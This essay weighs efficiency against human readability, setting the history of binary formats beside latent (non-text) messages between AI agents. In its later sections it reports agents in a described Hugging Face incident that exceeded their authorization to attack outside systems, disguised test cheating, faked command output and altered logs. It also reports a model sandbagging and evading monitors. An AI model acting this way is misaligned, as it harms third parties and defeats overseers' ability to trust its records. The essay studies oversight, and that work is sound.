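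Zhou and colleagues also blame the way models learn. A model trains by predicting the next token in a single stream of text, which gives it no built-in way to track who has which role. They attribute several known failures to these causes, including agents that repeat each other's work or report tasks they haven't done as finished. They want future models to exchange structured internal states directly.

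The mathematical part of the argument is correct, but it doesn't follow that agents need each other's complete state. Ordinary serialization also discards most of the sender's internal state. When a program sends 300 as JSON, the message omits where the sender kept the number in memory, which is why programs in different languages can use the same message. The message has to include the facts the receiver needs. The agent that wrote "Springfield" left one out, but it could have added "Illinois" with another token or two. A latent message also wouldn't fix an agent's false belief that it had finished a task, because it would transmit that belief too.

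Zhou and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that language has "irreplaceable advantages" when people need to interpret or debug a system. Liu also considers readability a decisive advantage of text, and recommends it when agents belong to different organisations or people have to review their work. His survey concludes that the evidence doesn't show latent messages are generally better. They are most promising for closely connected agents that run compatible models and exchange intermediate results.

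For cases that need both speed and review, Liu suggests sending a short readable statement with a latent message and binding the two cryptographically. A hash could prove that nobody had replaced the latent message after the agent sent it, but not that the statement described it accurately, and people still couldn't read the latent message itself.

### What deployed systems use

No deployed product is known to use BabelTele or latent messages between agents. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues wrote that the agents in every deployed system of this kind communicate in natural language. They don't cite a survey of products, and companies don't publish everything about their internal systems, but the technical requirements make the statement plausible. To send a latent message, a developer needs access to both models' internal numbers, and commercial services generally provide only text. The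 experiments therefore use models that researchers can download and run. A company that runs its own models has the same access and could use latent messages internally.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions a 2025 demonstration in which two agents detected that they were both machines and switched from speech to an acoustic protocol. The demonstration was not a deployed product, and sounds that follow a fixed protocol can be decoded, even if they seem strange to a listener.

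Products do reuse KV caches, but to avoid processing the same text twice. When a program sends a model the same text again, the provider can load the stored cache, which is why providers often charge less for repeated text. Liu distinguishes this from latent messages because it only saves computation. The text still exists, so a person can read what the model read.

BabelTele would be much easier to adopt than latent messages. It needs only a prompt and an ordinary commercial model, so a developer could start using it without anyone outside the company noticing.

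## When efficiency prevailed over ease of inspection

Developers who let agents exchange messages that people can't read expect to save more than they lose. Engineers of ordinary software have made the same choice for decades, with known results. This table compares six of their decisions:

| Case | Gain from binary | Who gained | One organisation controlled both ends? | Decoder came with the format? | Same meaning as the text? | Which format won |
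|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP/2 | Much smaller repeated headers | Visitors and websites | Partly, at Google | Yes, in browsers and other tools | Yes | Binary in browsers, while many scripts still use text |
| Protobuf at LinkedIn | 6.25% more throughput for responses | LinkedIn | Yes | Yes, with the schema | Yes | Binary |
| H.323, the rival of SIP | 36% fewer bytes per call, or 5% if SIP is compressed | Mobile networks | No | Yes, but it needed updates | No, the protocols differed | Text |
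| memcached's binary protocol | None in the example lookup | No clear winner | Often | Published layout only | Mostly | Text |
| The systemd journal | Much faster searches | Administrators | Yes | Yes | Yes, with added fields | Binary |
| CLP at Uber | Spark logs 169 times smaller | Uber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binary |

### Five conditions

The cases suggest five conditions that favour a switch to binary:

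- Programs send or store a very large number of messages.
- The saving is large compared with the cost of the whole task.
- One organisation controls both ends.
- People have a good decoder from the start.
- The text is already hidden, for example by encryption or compression, or programs disagree about what it means.

High volume isn't enough for a binary protocol to prevail, because SIP and memcached handled high volume with text. Many websites that used memcached also controlled both the client and the server, but memcached's binary protocol didn't make their messages smaller. H.323, the binary alternative to SIP, did save bytes, but nobody controlled all the phones and networks, and compressed SIP messages were almost as small.

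LinkedIn's average gain was only a few percent, which complicates the second condition. A company that pays for servers seems to care most about the total saving, while a person waiting for a task to finish cares more about what share of the wait it removes.

In all four cases where binary prevailed, there was a decoder. The decoders may not explain the switches, because an organisation that has already decided to switch has good reason to write one. The messages also kept their meaning in all four cases, so people could still use what they knew about them. Hidden text probably helped HTTP/2 and the journal, but LinkedIn switched without it.

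Six cases can't show how much each condition matters. They also come only from published accounts, and a company that tried a binary format and dropped it may have published nothing. The format was rarely the only change, either. HTTP/2, for example, also introduced shared connections.

### A break-even rule

A company can weigh the saving against the costs over a fixed period, such as a year. Binary pays when

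```
N × s  >  F + D × h × w
```

- N is the number of messages.
- s is the money saved per message.
- F is the cost of schemas and tools.
- D is the number of times someone has to debug a problem by reading messages.
- h is the number of extra hours this takes because the messages are binary.
- w is the cost of an hour of an engineer's time.

The following example is an illustration, but its saving per message is partly based on measurement. Martin Thompson, a programmer who specialises in fast software, reports in Mechanical Sympathy's *Simple Binary Encoding* (2014) that Protocol Buffers took about 1,000 nanoseconds to encode or decode a typical market data message. In TheServerSide's *Pass on the JSON and choose binary encoding formats instead*, he estimates that text is typically ten times slower. Switching from text to Protocol Buffers would therefore save 9,000 nanoseconds at each end,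 or 18 microseconds per message. If an hour of processor time costs 4 cents, the switch would save 20 cents per billion messages.

Suppose a company sends 500 trillion messages a year, about 16 million per second. Its engineers debug 400 problems a year, and their time costs $100 an hour. With basic tools, each problem takes two hours longer to debug in binary than in text. A good decoder costs another $20,000 a year and cuts the extra time to 15 minutes.

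| | Basic tools | Good decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Saving (N × s) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Schemas and tools (F) | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Extra debugging (D × h × w) | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Result | $30,000 loss | $20,000 gain |

With the decoder, the same messages produce a gain instead of a loss. The break-even point falls from 650 trillion messages a year to 400 trillion.

Even a company that sends a million messages per second would save only about $6,300 a year in processor time. Most companies would need another benefit to justify the switch, such as faster service that customers will pay for.

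The result also depends on the alternative, so a company should compare binary with the best text option, which might be JSON with compression or a faster parser. The rule assumes that whoever gets the saving also does the debugging. With a public interface, the company saves processor time while outside developers spend the extra hours debugging, so a switch could look profitable to the company and still drive developers away.

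### Stock-exchange messages: FIX and Simple Binary Encoding

Three further cases can test the conditions. Their outcomes are already known, so this is a weaker test than a prediction would be.

Trading firms and exchanges send each other orders and reports in FIX (Financial Information eXchange). Its original format is text, with a number to identify each field. An order to buy five contracts at 5,000.25 contains these fields, among others:

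```
54=1|38=5|44=5000.25|
```

Field 54 is the side of the trade (1 means buy), field 38 is the quantity, and field 44 is the price. The bars stand for an unprintable character that ends each field. People can read this only if they know the field numbers, so it's closer to memcached's "mg" command than to an email.

Simple Binary Encoding (SBE) puts fixed-size fields at fixed positions. A schema could give the side one byte, the quantity four and the price eight, with the price stored as a whole number of billionths. These fields would take 13 bytes instead of 21, but the main saving is in processing. A program can read the price directly, starting at the sixth byte, instead of searching text for field 44 and converting its characters into a number. Variable-length strings come at the end of an SBE message, so they don't shift the fixed fields.

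*Simple Binary Becomes A FIX Standard*, by Don Mendelson, a technical architect at the FIX Trading Community, which maintains the standard, explains why SBE was created. Converting between characters and binary numbers added delay, and several exchanges had invented their own binary formats to avoid it. A shared standard would save trading firms from supporting every exchange's format. SBE kept the business meaning of FIX messages, so only programmers had to learn something new.

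In Thompson's tests, encoding or decoding a message took about 25 nanoseconds with SBE and 1,000 with Protobuf. The exchange operator CME Group had commissioned him and a colleague to write the SBE software, so he was testing his own work. After Protobuf's creator suggested improvements, Protobuf became about a third faster in one of the Java tests, but SBE was still about 17 times as fast.

CME was already using a binary format for market data while orders were still sent as text. CME Group's *CME Globex Notice Beta* (2014) announced that SBE would replace FAST, which the FIX organisation had developed in 2005 to save bandwidth. CME Group (2020) planned to start binary order entry on 31 May 2020, and CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2021) set 28 March 2021 as the date when text would end on the same gateways.

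Customers on another set, the Convenience Gateways, had longer. CME Group's *CME Globex Notices* (2023) gave them until December 2024 to stop using text and required them to pass a certification test. CME later extended the deadline. According to *CME Globex Notices* (2025), from 2 March 2025 customers still using text had to pay $1,000 per week for each connection, and text would end on 6 April. The software supplier OnixS confirms that it did.

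CME didn't control its customers' software, but it could make them change it, so the third condition should include the power to compel the other side. The weekly charge also suggests that some customers would not have switched voluntarily, probably because the speed was worth less to them than the cost of switching.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lets customers use either format, so its figures allow a closer comparison. These are delays at its gateways in the first quarter of 2026, apparently in microseconds, from NYSE:

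| Market | Binary, median | FIX text, median | Binary, 99% take no longer than | FIX text, 99% take no longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE | 34 | 50 | 543 | 111 |
| NYSE American | 39 | 82 | 80 | 139 |
| NYSE Arca | 32 | 46 | 89 | 102 |
| NYSE Texas | 20 | 27 | 33 | 71 |
| NYSE National | 36 | 64 | 75 | 120 |

Binary messages had a lower median time on all five markets, by 7 to 43 microseconds. But on the main NYSE market, the slowest 1% of binary messages took much longer than the slowest 1% of text messages. This doesn't seem to be inherent to binary, because at the end of 2024 the corresponding figures were 88 microseconds for binary and 106 for text. The gateways may also differ in more than format, so encoding may not account for the whole gap.

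A few microseconds can decide which of two competing firms gets a trade, but they hardly matter to a fund that trades a few times a day. This may explain why the binary format, SBE, and the older FIX text format both survive. FX News Group's *ICE to introduce Binary Order API* reports that the exchange operator ICE would add SBE and keep FIX text for the foreseeable future. SBE became an international standard in 2025, yet FIX Trading Community's *Technical Standards* still describes the text format as the most widely used.

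It also remained possible to inspect messages at CME. Firms can get a copy of their order messages through the Drop Copy service, which delivers them as text even if the original order was binary. SBE's software can also save the schema in a form that log viewers and network monitors use to decode messages.

Schemas still require work each time they change. For one update to its market data, CME Group (2024) warned that some customers' systems would be unable to decode the new messages because they couldn't handle templates with added fields. In a later update to order messages, described in CME Group's *iLink SBE Schema Update*, older decoders could skip the additions if they used the length in the message header. F in the break-even rule therefore includes this recurring work.

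### WebAssembly: a binary format with an official text form

WebAssembly is a binary format for programs that run in web browsers. Before it, developers usually ran large C++ programs in a browser by compiling them to JavaScript, which is text. They often used asm.js, a restricted form of JavaScript that browsers could run quickly. But the browser had to parse the text first, and WebAssembly's *FAQ* says this could take 20 to 40 seconds for large programs on a phone.

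The following instructions add 3 and 4 in WebAssembly's text form:

```
i32.const 3
i32.const 4
i32.add
```

This takes 31 bytes. The binary form takes five, 41 03 41 04 6a in hexadecimal. The code 41 introduces a constant, and 6a adds the two numbers. The specification defines both forms, so a tool can convert the instructions exactly in either direction. Its designers wanted people to see the text form when they viewed a program's source in a browser, and to be able to write small programs by hand for testing or teaching.

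*Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) reports that WebAssembly code was on average 62.5% of the size of asm.js and ran 33.7% faster. In Firefox's engine, validating WebAssembly took less than 3% of the time needed to validate asm.js. The binary encoding probably contributed little to the faster execution, because browsers translate both formats into machine code before running them.

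Compressing both files with gzip reduces WebAssembly's size advantage over asm.js to only 10–20%, according to Mozilla's *Why WebAssembly is Faster Than asm.js* (2017). The article also reports that WebAssembly parses about ten times as fast, mostly because the format is binary. WebAssembly's developers report a gain of more than twentyfold in experiments. The format therefore mainly shortened the wait for a program to start.

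When Eich (2015), the creator of JavaScript, wrote about the project, a reader asked whether programmers would need all new tools to debug it. Eich said no and pointed to the planned text form. The reader had conceded that compiler-generated JavaScript could already be unintelligible, so the switch to binary reduced readability less than it seemed to.

The text form also doesn't recover everything the programmer wrote. WebAssembly refers to variables by number and keeps their original names only if the developer includes them in an optional section. A programmer can decode every instruction and still struggle to find the mistake in the C++ code. Mozilla's *Debugging WebAssembly Outside of the Browser* (2019) demonstrated a prototype that let programmers step through the original source with ordinary debuggers, which was previously impossible, according to the article. So the extra hours per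 problem, h, kept falling after the format was in use.

WebAssembly meets most of the conditions. Developers who compiled C++ with the tool Emscripten could switch to it by changing a setting. No single organisation controlled both ends, but the major browser makers designed the format together, and all their browsers supported it by 2018. So an agreement among a few powerful organisations can replace control by one.

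JavaScript remained in use alongside WebAssembly. People write and edit JavaScript directly, while a compiler usually produces WebAssembly, so the code that people read most stayed in text.

### Efficient XML Interchange: large savings, limited uptake

Efficient XML Interchange (EXI) is a binary form of XML, the wordy text format that Rose chose for BXXP. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, made it an official recommendation in March 2011. A charging station might send this XML to say that a car is charging:

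```
<charging>true</charging>
```

The text takes 25 bytes. If both programs have a schema that defines only this element and use EXI's strict settings, the message takes two bytes, 80 and 40 in hexadecimal. The first is a header. In the second, one bit identifies the element, another means "true", and the other six are padding. Like H.323's packed encoding, EXI omits anything the receiver can work out from the schema.

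EXI preserves the meaning of an XML document, and a decoder can turn the bytes back into XML, although strict settings discard comments and some formatting. By these measures, EXI had a better case for adoption than H.323, which was a different protocol from SIP. Yet no major browser adopted EXI, and most web services never used it.

EXI probably didn't catch on for websites because they couldn't make browsers or other companies support it, as CME could make its customers support its format. Nearly all browsers and companies could already unpack gzip, which removes much of XML's repetition without a shared schema. EXI would therefore have saved a typical website less than the two-byte example suggests, and the new tools were expensive. Many web developers were also moving from XML to JSON by then, so EXI might not have caught on even with better support.

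ISO 15118, an international standard for communication between electric cars and charging stations, uses EXI for the messages that control charging and payment. Small processors in the car and the station benefit from short messages that are easy to parse. The standard requires both sides to support EXI and gives them the same schema, so a manufacturer doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt it.

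## Where the precedent holds for AI agents and where it fails

One can argue from the history of binary formats that agents should be allowed to exchange latent messages, which consist of a model's internal numbers instead of words. Engineers gave up readable messages in web traffic, data centres and stock exchanges, and decoders then let people see most of what they had seen before. On this view, latent messages are unreadable only because the tools for decoding them are immature, so developers should use such messages where the savings are large enough and build the decoders as they go.

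Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from other precedents, that machines' messages should help machines complete tasks and keep their internal states aligned, whether or not people can follow them. Their precedents are KQML and FIPA's language, which gave every type of message a precise meaning, and agents that invented their own signals while learning a task together. KQML and FIPA's language support only part of this conclusion, because their precision came from definitions that people had written and could read. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from current practice, in which competing companies' coding agents have converged on a stream of text that both the user and the model can read.

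The precedent clearly covers agents that switch from JSON to Protocol Buffers, since a decoder still recovers the exact message. Extending it to latent messages requires four more assumptions: each message has one correct decoding, the sender isn't trying to mislead anyone, whoever saves the money also bears the harm from problems that go unnoticed, and text is less efficient.

### One right decoding

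A Protobuf decoder can misread a message and still pass a test that converts the message to text and back, then compares the bytes. For example, a decoder that misreads the ID 150 as 75 can pass because encoding 75 with the same wrong type gives back the original bytes. A programmer can find the correct type in the schema.

Nobody has written a schema for a latent message, and its effect depends on the model that receives it. Any translation into words is therefore an interpretation, and people may not notice if it is wrong.

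The most developed attempt at such a translation comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They work at Anthropic, and their method also uses a round trip:

1. The researchers record the hidden state at one layer of a model while it processes text.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, writes a short description of those numbers.
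3. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error.

The researchers score the result by comparing its error with the error from always guessing the average hidden state:

```
score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of guessing the average)
```

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives 3, the score is 0.7. An exact decoder would score 1, and the researchers' decoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the test is indirect because researchers don't know what a hidden state encodes, so they can't check a description against it.

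The descriptions are often useful. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the decoder's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse instead, then used the reconstructor to make the matching change to the model's hidden state. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time. The decoder also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker, which led researchers to training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

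The descriptions also contain many false details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about particular people or things and 24% for other details. The article also describes an experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Training normally starts from Claude's descriptions of sample texts, and in one version the experimenters told Claude to make them false:

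| Descriptions at the start of training | Final score | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The scores are almost the same even though one decoder's descriptions are nearly all false, possibly because both decoders usually quote the last word of the text correctly and the reconstructor relies heavily on it. The experiment used an older model and less training data than Anthropic used, and Claude judged which claims were plausible. The experiment still shows that a decoder can score well on the round trip while getting the content wrong, as with the Protobuf number.

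In these tests, people could compare the description with the text the model had been reading, but a latent message may have no such text. If an agent's message were about a flight to Springfield, Illinois, a decoder of this quality might report that it concerned travel and name the wrong city. Such a description could suggest what an investigator should look into, but it could not establish what one agent asked another to do.

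Decoding latent messages could also use more tokens than sending them saves. The experiment on Qwen limited each description to 150 tokens. In LatentMAS, the system in which agents pass each other their caches, an agent can take up to 80 latent steps, so describing them all could take 12,000 tokens. Agents that used text needed about 2,100 tokens for a whole science question. A company could decode a sample of its messages or the suspicious ones, but decoding everything would cancel the savings. LatentMAS sends caches, while the Anthropic decoder reads hidden states from one layer, so the software would have to save those hidden states too.

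### What investigators could read after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents that included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

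The text explained behaviour that would have made little sense from a record of the agents' actions alone. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing their tasks, and they could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead they spent days looking for ways to disguise the cheating, because they assumed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them, a check that OpenAI did not have.

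It also helped explain the attack. The investigators had a model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest period. Some agents had several reasons:

| Reason | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. But the investigators also found agents writing that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

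Readable characters didn't always make a message easy to understand. This was the first one on the main message board:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The agent was asking for ideas because it couldn't complete its assigned task as intended. Other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on related tasks. The investigators often needed much more context. Most of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of encoded files. The investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489. Many of the others were incomplete or damaged. The investigators inspected far fewer files than they could decode.

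The volume was a greater obstacle. One person spending 10 seconds on each of the about 63,000 messages that weren't files would need 175 hours to read them. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an action without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. Greenblatt wrote on X that the team didn't learn parts of the story it now considers essential until almost the end of the investigation. Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, points out another drawback of delegating the reading. People can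 get answers to their questions about a set of documents from a model, but they also think of new questions when they read the documents themselves.

Greenblatt considers the use of natural language a mitigating factor that may not last. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it, but they could still read what it had written. If the messages had been latent, they would have needed the model itself or a decoder already trained for it.

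### When the sender misleads

A programmer debugging a message usually assumes that any mistake in it is accidental. Security engineers can't assume this, as request smuggling shows, but a decoder still gives them firm evidence of what the receiver gets. If a sender puts a false number in a Protobuf field, the decoder shows that same false number.

A translation of a latent message gives no such guarantee. If developers penalised agents whenever a translation looked suspicious, training could favour messages that have the same effect but whose translations look harmless. This has not been observed, but it could happen without anyone intending it.

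Readable records can mislead too. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident found a way to make their transcripts show a false result for a command. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or just over 7%. The cases it found were small and obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". More careful falsification would have been harder to detect. The summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer. Investigators may have learned so much from the text partly because the agents weren't hiding from them.

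Future models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that people or programs reading the chain of thought are less likely to detect misconduct by GPT-6 Astra than by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

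The same report describes Astra as better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags are weaker evidence if monitors also miss more misbehaviour, but OpenAI's other tests also favoured Astra.

People can read every word a model writes and still not know why it acted. Messages between agents are better evidence than a model's written reasoning in one respect, because a request has to contain enough information for the receiver to act on it, while a model may be able to act without writing down its reasons.

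OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that examine more than the chain of thought, and decoders for hidden states could help. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that the model suspected it was being tested, even though it hadn't written this. They also gave their decoder to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents found the cause of its behaviour more often than agents with other tools. Both uses involved models that write ordinary text. Better decoders would make latent messages less risky, but they would also improve oversight of agents that communicate in words, so they don't by themselves justify giving up words.

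### Who pays for undetected misconduct

The break-even rule includes the company's debugging costs but not the harm its agents may do to others. If the agents break into someone else's systems, much of the harm falls on people who had no say in the choice of format.

In the earlier example, a company with a good decoder gained $20,000 a year by switching to binary. Suppose another company makes the same gain by switching its agents to latent messages, but this raises the yearly chance of a serious undetected incident by one percentage point. The incident would cost $10 million, and the company would pay a tenth of that. These figures are invented to show the effect:

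| | For the company | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain before incidents | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of incidents | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Result | $10,000 gain | $80,000 loss |

The company would switch, and from its own point of view that would be the correct choice. Liability for the full damage would change its decision, but only if someone could trace the damage to the company's agents, and latent messages could make that harder.

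One company's choice can also put pressure on others. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which run their internal numbers through the same layers several times before producing a token. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Their alarm didn't depend on the design making Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. With such a standard, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable would be at less risk of losing business to one that doesn't.

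### The efficiency of text for language models

Ordinary programs must convert data to text and back to exchange messages in text, but language models learn from text, so they can read a message in words without an adapter. De Masi calls this representational compatibility. A coding agent can write a command that the computer can run and the user can read.

De Masi supports the argument with two earlier studies. In one, a text interface designed for agents beat an ordinary Linux command line by 10.7 percentage points on programming tasks. In the other, agents that acted by writing Python code had success rates up to 20% higher than those that used JSON. Both studies compared two kinds of text, so they show that the kind of text matters but not that text is better than latent messages.

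Latent messages are hard to pass between different models, which is stronger evidence for using text. Making text unreadable to humans can also remove some of its advantage, since some models needed far more reasoning to read BabelTele.

But the advantage depends on how developers train models, which they can change. LatentMAS already saves most of the output tokens when all the agents run the same model. *How AI is learning to think in secret* describes readable reasoning as a side effect of models that improve their answers by writing intermediate steps. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called monitoring the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". FTP's designers changed its commands to words partly so that people could type them. If models reason in words only because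 it currently works well, developers may have no similar requirement to keep the words once something else works better.

### Which engineering practices carry over

Some of the practices that kept binary formats inspectable could also work for agents:

| Practice | Example from ordinary software | Possible with latent messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Release a decoder with the format | WebAssembly's text form | Only an approximate one |
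| Permit one interpretation | The single length field in an HTTP/2 frame | For the numbers and their effect, but not for their meaning in words |
| Keep a readable fallback | LinkedIn's switch back to JSON | Yes, but agents may behave differently |
| Record what the receiver acted on | CME's copies of order messages | Yes, if someone also keeps the model |

A company that deploys latent messages could train a decoder and release it at the same time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and decoders for several open models. The company would also have to publish the decoder's error rates, because users can't rely on its output as they can on a Protobuf decoder's. It would have to check or retrain the decoder whenever it changed the model. Liu lists versioning and security among the problems with latent messages.

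If developers fix the model version and the point where a latent message enters the model, they can at least replay the message and get nearly the same result. They can also remove the message or swap in another, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches, and see whether the receiver's answer changes. These tests can show that a message caused an action even if nobody can say what the message meant.

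Giving agents a readable fallback is easy, but relying on it is harder. LinkedIn's programs sent the same data in either format, so a developer who switched to JSON could expect the same behaviour. Agents may make different decisions when they switch from latent messages to words, so misconduct that disappears in the readable run could still occur when they use latent messages. A company could instead require words whenever one agent asks another to do something with consequences outside the system, such as making a payment. The receiver would have to decide without any latent message about the same decision.

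Storing latent messages is practical despite their size. If each of the 63,000 messages in the Hugging Face investigation had 30 tokens, they would take up about 8 megabytes as text. As caches from the small model Deng and colleagues used, they would take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The company would also need to keep the exact version of the model and any decoder or adapter, because the caches are of little use without them.

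The records have to be stored where the agents can't change them. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident altered logs they could reach, but METR saw no sign that they had edited the main transcripts afterwards. Most of those transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset. Some questions also can't be answered from messages alone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to find out which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. They can do that only if the company keeps records of how it trained and deployed the agents, whichever format the agents use to communicate.
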